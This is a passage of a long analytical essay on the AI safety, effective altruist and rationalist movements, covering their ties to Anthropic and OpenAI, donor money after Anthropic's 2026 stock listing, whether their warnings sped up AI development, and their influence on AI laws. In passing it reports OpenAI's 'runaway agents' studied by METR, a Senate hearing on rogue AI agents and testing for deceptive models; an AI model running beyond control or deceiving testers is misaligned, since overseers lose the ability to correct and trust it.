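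The table provides some evidence against the idea that the ties soften criticism. CAIS and Encode asked for more than Anthropic wanted in 2024. Encode also filed a brief against OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, and OpenAI later subpoenaed it in a related lawsuit. METR's report on OpenAI's runaway agents in August 2026 embarrassed OpenAI, whose permission METR needs for future tests. When the Federal Trade Commission began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed nobody in the safety community objecting.

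But most of these examples concern OpenAI, and the groups' closest ties are now with Anthropic. On three of the four measures, the groups and Anthropic ended up on the same side, so the table cannot show what would happen if Public First wanted something that Anthropic opposed. A comparison of public positions also misses any researcher who decides not to publish a criticism of a friend's employer. A better test would compare how the same groups responded to similar safety failures at Anthropic and OpenAI.

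Elmore's claim has the most support, at least in OpenAI's case. Coefficient Giving gave the company $30 million and held a seat on its board, and some of Coefficient Giving's people had close friends on OpenAI's staff. OpenAI still opposed the most important safety bill that groups in the same network had backed in 2024. The directors tried to use their formal power over Altman in 2023, but failed within days because the staff sided with him. A board seat is about the strongest access an outsider can have to a company, but it gave little influence once employees and investors wanted a different outcome.

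Anthropic is a better example for people who defend working from inside. It has funded Public First and promised to let outside evaluators work within the company, but it has not agreed to slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's prospectus makes clear that any measure beyond the evaluators has to apply across the industry. He adds that the prospectus describes recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems, as central to the business, and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. The employees who signed July's open letter wanted the government to slow this automation of AI development.

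Together with employees, the founders can also overrule the trust that elects most of the directors. Mowshowitz thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". People who joined Anthropic to make it more cautious have therefore won useful concessions, but not on the question that worries them most.

Defenders of the ties also point to what insiders know. Much of what the public has learned about safety at these companies came from people who worked there or whom the companies let in. In autumn 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Mowshowitz lists Chris Painter, METR's president, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, among the witnesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, also testified. A movement that refused all contact with the companies would have had fewer such people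 to send. This defence is stronger for former employees, who can speak from experience without needing a company's goodwill, than for groups that need continued access.

Mowshowitz makes a different argument against the claim that warnings about extinction are marketing or regulatory capture. Palisade Research, a safety group, published interviews about existential risk with current and former employees of AI companies. Most people who speak in such interviews are former employees. Mowshowitz says the companies discourage current staff from talking, mainly through cultural pressure but sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that a company that wanted to spread fear would have no reason to do this, and its most worried employees would not feel they had to resign before speaking. He cites Robert O'Callahan, who left a Google team designing AI chips because he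 thought AI was already advancing too fast.

This argument is good against the idea that companies want everyone to be frightened, but weaker against the charge of capture. Executives who hoped to shape a law would still want to choose who spoke for the company and when, as most large firms do. Amodei's essay came out only four days after Coxon resigned. The discouragement is also incomplete, since Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and remained at Anthropic.

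Mowshowitz has better evidence in Anthropic's prospectus. He found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. If talk of extinction were mainly meant to make the product sound powerful, a document written to attract investors would be an obvious place for it. Anthropic seems to have judged that the subject would put investors off.

### Money from the stock listings

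So far the groups have depended on a few donors and one company. Anthropic's employees could soon give far more. Before Anthropic listed its shares, Leicht warned in *The Flood* that the groups that lobby and campaign on AI safety were not ready for the money.

He argues that Washington has only a handful of safety groups with experienced lobbyists, respected super PACs and contacts in both parties, and that most of them use similar tactics. Employees who become rich and want to influence policy will therefore either give these few groups more than they can use well or give nothing. He expects heavy spending through a few visible groups to provoke opponents and make politicians suspicious. Industry spending had already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. The existing groups have little reason to welcome competitors who might take some of the money.

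Leicht's example is the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules for frontier AI into federal law and strengthened the federal centre that tests AI systems. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, a change the industry had long wanted. Prominent safety groups rejected it forcefully. ARI ran advertisements against Trahan that omitted the draft's safety measures and linked the preemption of state laws to murders and school shootings.

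Leicht says he liked the draft but accepts that it would probably have failed anyway. He worries that other politicians will learn not to propose compromises. ARI's campaign is also relevant to the question of capture, because a group connected to a network that Anthropic funds was attacking something the industry wanted. But it doesn't show ARI defying Anthropic, which had itself opposed the 2025 moratorium. Public First has not changed its position. After the November elections it set out plans to seek federal laws that leave states free to regulate, according to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026).

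Leicht wants donors to support a wider range of groups, including some that could work with politicians the current groups alienate. That would help with the tactical problem he describes but do less to reduce dependence on the companies, because a hundred new donors who all hold Anthropic shares would still have a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

Anthropic's listing has now happened. The company filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after selling shares at $83 each. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous listing, according to Canelakes (2026), in *Voluntary, revocable*. She describes three sources of possible giving:

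| Source | Estimated value | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable for giving it out |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts | $76 billion at $95 a share | Most holders cannot yet sell or give away most of their shares |
| The seven founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | The promise is voluntary and they can revoke it |

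All three depend on the share price, which fell below its listing price the following week, according to Dagens PS. No one knows how much of the money will go to AI safety. Animal welfare is popular among Anthropic's employees, Takvim reports, and Peter Singer hopes the money will help people in extreme poverty. The founders also don't all give to the same political causes. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) describes Tom Brown as a new donor to Republican causes.

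American law also limits how the money can be used. Much of the employees' giving will pass through donor-advised funds, which cannot pay for election campaigns but can support think tanks and fellowships. These donations could therefore greatly expand the inside work that critics already complain about. The Public Benefit Fund could make safety groups depend on Anthropic even more directly because it belongs to the company, which says it might make large donations to established non-profits, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

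Some people can already spend freely. Under the prospectus, each founder was to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering, worth about $280 million before tax at $83 a share. Any one of them could cover everything Public First Action has reported raising and still have most of that money left. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

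SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Google and Meta have traded publicly for years. OpenAI has not listed. Altman said in September that the company would not rush (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026), and by 1 December it had postponed its listing to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Anthropic's employees will therefore probably be the first to test Leicht's warning on a large scale. Many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

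## The charge that their warnings sped up AI development

Some critics say that people who spent two decades warning about superintelligent machines convinced ambitious engineers that such machines were possible, and that the engineers then set out to build them. Quite a few people inside the movements partly agree. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who help run LessWrong, wrote that "we had a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning that powerful AI is coming much sooner because of them. They thought a world without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably be better, though they were unsure. The economist Tyler Cowen, who quoted them in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), agreed that the movements had been remarkably influential but disagreed about whether that was bad.

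### Landau-Taylor's argument

Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics and has known the rationalists for years, made the fullest case in January 2025. His argument runs as follows:

1. Advocates told entrepreneurs and scientists that superintelligent AI was achievable and would be immensely powerful.
2. Some of those people took the power more seriously than the danger. They founded companies to build such AI, with money and recruits from the movements.
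3. Advocates are now telling governments the same thing.
4. For a century, whenever someone has convinced the US government that a new technology matters, it has developed that technology for military purposes. It would do the same with AI, probably employing the same researchers.
5. Slowing AI down helps only if society uses the extra time well. American institutions are getting worse, so a delay of five or ten years could leave less capable people in charge.
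6. The campaign is therefore likely to speed AI up again, and any delay it did win would not make anyone safer.

The history in the first two steps could be right even if the prediction about governments is wrong. Landau-Taylor sees no good reason to think superintelligence is close, and says that if it were, he would want it sooner, before institutions decay further. So his complaint is that the movements have failed by their own standard, not that faster AI is bad.

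Landau-Taylor thinks the advocates could have foreseen that their warnings would speed up AI development. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them then the head of MIRI, why they expected publicity to help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. He says both knew the objection and found it plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm. His account relies on his memory of private conversations, but it is consistent with the fear of a race that kept many advocates away from publicity for years. Landau-Taylor admits that he wrongly expected a contest with foreign governments, like the Space Race, rather than American companies competing for profit.

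### DeepMind and Peter Thiel

The investor Peter Thiel gave money to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute (now MIRI) and paid for its annual conference. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, records that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis met Thiel at this conference and won his backing. Yudkowsky and Soares tell much the same story in their book, according to a commenter on the LessWrong post *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, who dates the introduction to the 2010 event. Hassabis has said he won Thiel over by talking about chess at a party in Thiel's house. Business Insider (2023) quotes him as saying, "I was preparing for that meeting for a year."

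Nobody seriously disputes the meeting or the investment. Whether DeepMind would have failed without them is a matter of inference. Hassabis has said that in 2010 "almost nobody was working in AI" and that everyone considered it a dead end, according to a transcript in Versolexis' *Why AGI Is Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution*. If so, he had few other investors to turn to. But Hassabis had prepared for a year to meet Thiel, and would probably have found another way to reach him.

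Yudkowsky's circle helped DeepMind find its first big investor, but the evidence suggests that its founders didn't get the ambition to build AGI from him. Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg had popularised the term "AGI" and was writing blog posts that predicted when it would arrive. Legg did comment on the blog where Yudkowsky then wrote, and the Singularity Institute once gave Legg a cash prize. The LessWrong commenter who lists these ties still thinks Legg came out of the same intellectual scene as Yudkowsky and was not exactly his convert.

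Landau-Taylor calls Jaan Tallinn another "critical early investor". Tallinn did invest early, but his role was hardly decisive. He has said that his fund skipped DeepMind's first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

### OpenAI's founding

Early in 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on the future of AI. Landau-Taylor says that Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety there, and both helped found OpenAI later that year. He calls the conference the more immediate inspiration for the company. But his only evidence is the order of events, and Musk and Sutskever might have attended the conference and helped found OpenAI because they already cared about AI.

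The founders gave another motive at the time. According to Fortune (2023), they made OpenAI a non-profit because Google had bought DeepMind for $600 million the year before and they feared that Google's lead would grow into a monopoly. This doesn't rule out the movements' influence, since someone who expects AI to transform the world has much more reason to worry about who owns it.

Sam Altman gave more direct testimony in early 2023, when he posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", had got "many of us interested in AGI" and had helped DeepMind get funded. The newsletter Smoking Robot reproduces the post and presents it as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had recently been blaming people like Altman for humanity's likely end. Altman had an interest in embarrassing a critic, and "more than anyone else" is hard to take literally because other people invented the technology.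 He is still a good witness to what interested him and his colleagues, but a weaker one on DeepMind's fundraising, in which he had no part.

Yudkowsky has said that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". Some people in the movements want to distinguish his work from the money OpenAI later received. A commenter on the LessWrong retrospective *What Just Happened* argued that MIRI's research did not make the situation much worse, but that Coefficient Giving's funding of OpenAI did. The grant came more than a year after OpenAI began, so it could not have caused the company's founding, only helped it grow or influenced its direction.

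If Google's purchase of DeepMind led to OpenAI, then whoever helped DeepMind also helped bring about OpenAI, and later Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. But each step in this argument adds uncertainty. It assumes that DeepMind needed the introduction to Thiel, that OpenAI needed DeepMind, and that the rapid growth of language models needed OpenAI. If each of these has an even chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in eight. The claim that Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's writing directly inspired OpenAI's founders is better supported and does not depend on this chain.

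### The recruiting of researchers

Landau-Taylor also says that the movements recruited, inspired and sometimes trained "a substantial fraction of the top research talent" at the leading companies. Those companies did recruit at effective altruist conferences, but he doesn't say how many people they hired there, and nobody knows how many of the recruits would have worked on AI anyway.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* uses an analogy to show how much AI safety advocates and AI developers mixed socially. He asks readers to imagine oil companies and environmentalists as one happy community that goes to the same parties, where Greta Thunberg might tire of protesting and become a coal baron. He points out that DeepMind and OpenAI had two of the biggest AI safety teams and were also the two biggest developers. In that setting, someone could move from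 safety research to building stronger models without changing employer or friends.

A few people in the right jobs probably mattered more than the total number of people involved. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, both signatories of the Giving What We Can pledge, worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and Amodei co-led the team behind it and GPT-2. henryaj writes in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that many OpenAI researchers doubted Amodei's plan to scale up so steeply would work, and some wanted to go more gradually. He insisted, and other leaders backed him. This is the best evidence that people linked to effective altruism advanced the technology itself. But Amodei had already worked on AI at Baidu and Google, so the movement's concerns may have influenced which company he joined without bringing him into the field.

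### How much later AI would otherwise have come

Estimating the effect means comparing today's AI with the AI that would exist if neither movement had taken an interest in it. For that AI to be far behind today's, say by ten years, several things would have to be true.

For most of the 2010s, progress in computing power did not depend on effective altruists or rationalists, contrary to one assumption behind the charge. Researchers trained their networks on graphics chips that Nvidia had developed mainly for video games, and those chips would have kept improving without either group. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, demand for AI began to drive chip investment, so an earlier boom in chatbots may also have brought forward the hardware for the next models.

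Two of the main scientific results in modern AI came from outside the companies that the effective altruist and rationalist movements helped to found, which weakens the claim that such results depended on the movements. In 2012 a neural network built at the University of Toronto won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google bought the team's company the following year. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. However, Ilya Sutskever, who worked on the Toronto network, later co-founded OpenAI.

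Commercial interest is the hardest condition to judge. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten recalls that hoping to make money from AI seemed "kind of crazy" in 2015, and that OpenAI's donors probably assumed they would never get their money back. If that is right, only people with some other motive would have paid for such research, and the warnings gave them one. This is the best argument that AI development would have been substantially delayed without the warnings. But Google had just spent $600 million on DeepMind, so at least one rich company was willing to pay for AI research well before it earned much.

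The size of the effect can be roughly estimated from the computation used to train the largest models, which grew about fourfold a year in the early 2020s. At that rate, if OpenAI was willing to use ten times as much as anyone else would have, it reached each level about 20 months early. To be ten years early, it would have needed about a million times as much, which is absurd. The weak point of this estimate is the growth rate, since OpenAI's success pushed others to spend more. If rivals would only have doubled their computation each year without OpenAI's example, the same tenfold difference would mean OpenAI reached each level a little over three years early.

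An acceleration of one to three years therefore seems plausible, though it could be much less. Someone who had heard Habryka and Pace's view discussed in person understood "quite large" to mean perhaps more than a decade. That would require Google to have had the transformer and the chips for years without training large models on them. Google might well have been slower to release a chatbot, because it had a search business and a reputation to protect. henryaj writes that Anthropic was privately testing an early Claude before ChatGPT came out, which shows that OpenAI was not the only company developing a chatbot. But Anthropic came from the same circle, so this doesn't show how fast ordinary companies would have moved.

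Many rationalists reply that market forces would have produced AGI sooner or later, so the only choice was whether it came with a warning. In the Toxoplasma discussion, one commenter asks what people are supposed to do if saying that something could kill everyone makes others want to build it, since they would presumably build it without the warning too. Another says nobody should blame Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity for Hiroshima. That comparison is too favorable to the movements, because Einstein had no idea of a bomb in 1905, whereas by Landau-Taylor's account the rationalists knew the risk of publicity. Leo Szilard, whom henryaj brings up, is a closer parallel. He saw early that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb, withheld his findings and urged colleagues to do the same, but such secrecy can only delay development until somebody else has the same idea.

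*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects that people who blame the movements tend to assume companies would have cared about safety anyway. It imagines a world in which Yudkowsky never spoke to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and leading scientists never became worried. In that world, AI might have come later, and the firms building it might have had no safety teams. The objection is fair, but it concedes that the movements sped AI up and addresses only whether they did more good than harm.

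### Whether warnings lead governments to build

Landau-Taylor expects the same thing to happen with governments. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that language models lead to AGI, thinks it already has. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who declared AGI imminent gave the AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. His example is the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. When Amodei refused to let the military use the company's AI for mass surveillance or for weapons without a human in the loop, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the warnings made Hegseth want the technology more, and that rationalists could not foresee this because they expect officials to respond sensibly to careful arguments.

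Marcus writes that governments "have taken it by force", but in the episode he describes, Hegseth found a more willing supplier, which falls well short of seizure. Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" the reason. Hegseth openly despises effective altruism, though he could have ignored effective altruists' warnings of danger and still believed their claims about AI's power. But he would also have heard about that power from the companies' sales staff, and could see for himself what the products did. To show that the warnings mattered, Marcus would need officials or documents that cite them as a reason for wanting the technology, and he offers none.

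The argument also depends on how capable AI is. Marcus and Mock think the forecasts have mostly been wrong. An Economist editorial from October 2026, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, credits effective altruists with impressive, repeated success in predicting AI's rapid progress. If the Economist is closer to the truth, armies would have wanted AI regardless of who warned about it, and the movements are less to blame for military interest.

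Landau-Taylor's claim about the past century is also too sweeping. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten points to treaties restricting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But governments signed most of these after building the weapons, so the treaties show that governments can restrict a technology but not that they do so before developing it.

Some of Landau-Taylor's rationalist readers conceded much of the argument. One said that advocates had mostly avoided governments until the early 2020s because they feared military use of AI. Another argued that state money could help safety more than it helped AI companies, because in early 2025 the world spent roughly $0.1 billion a year on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable. On those estimates, a government that put $1 billion into each would multiply safety spending by eleven and raise capabilities spending by half a per cent.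 But a military programme would be unlikely to divide its money evenly, and it could offer developers electricity, sites and secret data that they can't easily buy.

### Export controls and the idea of a race

Jacob Davis made a more specific accusation in the socialist magazine Jacobin. In *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), he called longtermists "key players" in the Biden administration's October 2022 decision to restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), he added that effective altruist think tanks had used their access to the White House to cast AI as a new arms race.

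The careers he cites are real. Jason Matheny, who once worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and was the first head of the Georgetown think tank CSET, urged Congress in 2020 to control exports of chipmaking equipment. He then held a senior technology post in the White House while officials were preparing the rules. Saif Khan repeatedly argued for export controls at CSET, which Coefficient Giving funded, before joining the National Security Council in 2021. People linked to effective altruism therefore probably helped shape the policy, but it is much less certain that the policy depended on them.

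The Biden administration had its own reasons for the controls. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said they could hurt adversaries and over time "degrade their battlefield capabilities" (quoted in Steinfeld 2025). This is an ordinary military aim that doesn't depend on concern about existential risk.

People can also support the controls without wanting a race. One reason to restrict chips is that a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. Khan asked the Senate in 2021 for both tight controls and cooperation with China to "avoid races to the bottom". These requests are consistent if the aim is to slow the most dangerous work everywhere, though Davis found them paradoxical. Landau-Taylor reports that the coalition is divided, with some members backing controls to preserve the West's lead and others wanting conciliation with China and a treaty. Many safety advocates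 would also accept limits on American companies, which is a good test of a supporter's motives because someone who simply wanted to win would reject them.

People who want to win an AI race with China disagree about export controls on chips. Phenomenal World (2025) recounts how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded President Trump to lift a ban on selling China the H20 chip by arguing that America gains if China depends on American designs. Advocates of controls were appalled. Support for controls is therefore a poor guide to whether someone wants a race. The episode also suggests that the people Davis described had lost much of their influence by 2025.

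The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) cites reports of equipment shortages, severe bottlenecks and limited yields of usable chips at Chinese manufacturers. The controls may also have sped up American AI indirectly, by encouraging politicians to see any slowdown as helping China. Davis's criticism is strongest here, because safety advocates who justify controls by the need to stay ahead supply an argument against their other demands. The commenter on Astral Codex Ten who mentioned treaties says that a couple of venture capitalists are promoting the idea of an AI race to make people afraid of slowing down. If so, the movements are not the only source of that idea, but their think tanks had made it more respectable in Washington.

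Davis's first article set off an argument about who counts as a longtermist in the EA Forum thread *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*. Davis had named Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, who chaired a national commission that wanted America to stay two generations ahead of China in chips. Several commenters objected that Schmidt has never argued from the interests of future generations and sees AI much as others saw the nuclear bomb, as something dangerous that America should build first. They are probably right about Schmidt, though one of them thought the case against Matheny was considerably better. Another said that if influential people do harm in the name of AI risk, the movement should count that against itself, whatever those people call themselves. That seems fair if the movement trained or funded them, but not if they merely borrowed its language.

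### What delay would be for

Landau-Taylor says that people who want to slow AI down can't explain why going slower would lead to better decisions. His rationalist readers most often answer that he mistook their purpose, which is to gain time for technical research on controlling AI. That research accumulates whether or not governments improve. An effective altruist reader added that slower progress would leave more time to learn from accidents short of catastrophe.

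Both are real mechanisms, so Landau-Taylor is wrong that no one has offered any. It is less clear whether researchers would use the time well. One of the same readers had become pessimistic that even 100 years of work would solve the technical problems, and now put more hope in raising human intelligence. Yudkowsky's plan to halt AI until people have greatly enhanced human minds rests on the same hope. Landau-Taylor considers the plan hopelessly impractical but concedes that it would help if all its assumptions were true.

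He would rather see people improve governments, universities and companies in general, which would help whenever AGI arrives and would be worth doing even if it never does. That is sensible but slow, and by his own account American institutions have been getting worse for decades despite many people's efforts to improve them. His point that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive is also weaker than it looks, because people can reasonably prepare for an event without knowing its date, as a city does when it builds flood defences.

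### The calls to slow down in 2026

When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026 and his rivals agreed, both sides could claim support. Defenders could say that the warnings had eventually worked. The people running several of the leading companies had taken the danger seriously for years, and executives who had come to AI purely for profit might never have made such a call. The Economist's editorial grants that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic so that people who understood the dangers would control AI's development, and that "to a degree, they now do". That same month, OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model because it appeared too dangerous in testing, a more costly step than signing a statement.

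The editorial also says that by creating more companies, and so more competition, effective altruists "have probably accelerated AI's progress". The calls to slow down tend to support this. Amodei asked for measures that would bind the whole industry because a company that slowed alone would expect its rivals to overtake it. Several of those rivals exist partly because of the movements' money, ideas or people. Even if a slowdown came about, it would not disprove that AI development had been sped up earlier. It could make up for the lost time, but only if it lasted at least as long as the acceleration had, which is a year or more on the estimate above.

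## How much of AI law and policy can be traced to them

Effective altruists and rationalists have spent heavily on getting governments to restrain AI development. Their effect on law is easier to check than their effect on the technology, because bills have drafts, sponsors and votes. It is still easy to exaggerate, since many other people wanted AI regulated and politicians had their own reasons.

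### How to trace influence

A group has influenced a law if the law would otherwise not exist or would look noticeably different. Four questions help to establish this:

1. Did linked groups propose the measure, or did they join a campaign that others had begun?
2. Did their text survive into the final version?
3. Who else wanted it?
4. Would it probably have happened without them?

Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, so that answer is always a judgement, and the other answers are evidence for it.

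Critics and admirers of the movements often rely on weaker evidence. Access, such as having a Horizon fellow in a Senate office, shows that an official heard a group out, but officials hear out many people whose advice they ignore. Funders tend to support people who already agree with them, so a grant may pay for advice that a think tank would have given anyway. When a law matches a group's position, lawmakers and the group may both have taken the idea from somewhere else, or the group may have endorsed whatever looked likely to pass.

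Participants' own accounts help, with some discounting. Advocates have donors to impress, and politicians like to have thought of things themselves.

### Biden's order and the British institute

Most of President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with issues such as discrimination, workers' rights and immigration, on which the two movements had done little advocacy. The part closest to their concerns required companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model from theft and what their safety tests had found. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff, including the scientist Jeff Alstott, had helped to draft these reporting rules.

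This evidence of influence is unusually direct, but it doesn't show that Coefficient Giving's grants to RAND produced the result. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* points out that Alstott and RAND's head, Jason Matheny, had both worked in Biden's White House. Officials would probably have listened to them without the grants. They also didn't get everything they wanted, since the order didn't require licensing, which Matheny had recommended to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post.

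The White House would almost certainly have issued some AI order without RAND. Leading companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models and share information about risks. It is less likely that the order would have included the same reporting rules.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but legislators have since used its 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53, a Utah bill and the main federal proposal of 2026. RAND's staff were only some of the people who worked on the order, so the threshold did not necessarily come from them.

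In Britain, Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023, gave it £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Politico claims in its investigation that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI, but it makes the claim in one sentence, without names or numbers. The taskforce's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had called in spring 2023 for a slower race towards what he termed God-like AI. This shows that he shared the movements' worry, but it isn't evidence that he belonged to either.

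Others had their own reasons for wanting such a body. Sunak hoped Britain could lead the world in some area of technology, and Tony Blair's institute proposed a state AI laboratory in June 2023. Some kind of British institute was therefore likely. The movements probably had more effect on its work than on its creation, because much of its technical staff came from a field they had built, and those staff made bioweapons and loss of control early priorities. The Labour government kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It has no legal power to demand a model for testing.

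### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use and had no rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Later that year the Future of Life Institute, which is linked to the effective altruism and rationalist communities, argued that the Act should cover such models. Member governments were already debating the question before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

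By 2023 the Future of Life Institute was not alone in wanting binding EU rules for general-purpose AI. The European Parliament, the AI Now Institute and dozens of academics wanted them too, including Timnit Gebru, a fierce critic of effective altruism. The release of ChatGPT would probably have made lawmakers address the issue even if the Future of Life Institute had never raised it. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules with codes of conduct that companies would write for themselves, but they failed.

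The final Act puts basic duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into the second group. The heavier duties are closer to the movements' way of thinking. People linked to the movements also helped to write the code of practice that explains how to comply. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Coefficient Giving has funded, was vice-chair of one of its working groups. Another was chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shares the worry about extinction but came to it late and from outside the movements.

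### California and New York

In California, a bill's "sponsor" can be an outside organisation that proposes it, often helps to draft it and then lobbies for it, while its author is a legislator. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, which is much stronger evidence of influence than a letter of support would be. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, had published an outline in September 2023 and might have legislated anyway. But the bill included a duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe, backed by lawsuits and the ability to shut a model down. Groups linked to the two communities wanted this, and few others were asking for it. The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024.

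Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of how people used them. He then asked a group of experts to advise him. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. Their report of June 2025 recommended public disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and State Senator Scott Wiener built SB 53 around much the same measures. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

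Encode and the Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53, but its content also reflects advice from people outside the movements, and it lacks the duty of care and the shutdown requirement. It requires little of companies. Charlie Bullock notes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in cursory terms. Bullock works at the Institute for Law & AI, which Coefficient Giving has funded, and considers the law's light touch good on the whole.

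Lawmakers have copied SB 53's wording more widely than anything else the linked groups worked on. According to Bullock, New York and Illinois have adopted substantially identical transparency provisions, and a federal draft includes some of them "almost verbatim".

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman with a degree in computer science, and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote New York's RAISE Act, with support from Encode. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. Unlike California's law, it gives a state agency some power to write detailed rules. Bores seems to have needed little persuading, so groups linked to effective altruism and the rationalist community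 probably had more influence on the template he worked from than on his decision to act.

### The vote against the moratorium

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. ARI and Encode had campaigned against the moratorium, but so had many others. The National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) reproduces a May 2025 letter in which civil-rights and consumer groups called the provision's scope "sweeping" and raised concerns about hiring, housing, health care and policing. The children's charity Common Sense Media, with ARI as one of its partners, gathered more than 60,000 signatures against the moratorium, according to its *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce AI Safety Laws*. Republican governors and most states' attorneys general also objected.

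The margin also overstates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn had agreed to a weaker version with Ted Cruz, its main backer in the Senate, but dropped the deal the night before the vote. Once it was clear the moratorium would fail, even Cruz voted to remove it. Blackburn wanted to protect children and Tennessee's musicians, and her change of mind explains the result better than anything a safety group did.

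| Measure | Did linked groups propose it? | Did their text survive? | Who else wanted it? | Likely without them? | Influence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (2023) | In part: the reporting rules | Yes, until January 2025; licensing never got in | White House staff, civil-rights advocates | An order, yes; the same reporting rules, less likely | Moderate on reporting, small elsewhere | Medium |
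| British AI Safety Institute (2023) | Among several proposers | Not applicable | Sunak, the Tony Blair Institute | Some institute, yes; the same priorities, less likely | Strong on its work, moderate on its existence | Medium |
| EU general-purpose model rules (2024) | Among the first | Partly, in the systemic-risk tier | European Parliament, AI Now | Yes, in some form | Moderate | Medium |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Yes | Vetoed | Some unions and campaigners | No | Strong, but it failed | High |
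| SB 53 (2025) | Yes, with others | Disclosure did; the duty of care did not | Newsom's expert group | A weaker law, perhaps | Strong | Medium |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Supported and partly inspired it | Disclosure did; the release ban did not | Bores and Gounardes | Possibly | Moderate | Low |
| Vote on the moratorium (2025) | No, they joined a wide coalition | Not applicable | Governors, attorneys general, children's and consumer groups | Yes | Small | High |

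### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 linked groups had to decide whether to accept a federal version of their own state laws if it also limited what states could do. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that overrode state AI laws. Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. On 4 June they published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, open for comment but not yet introduced.

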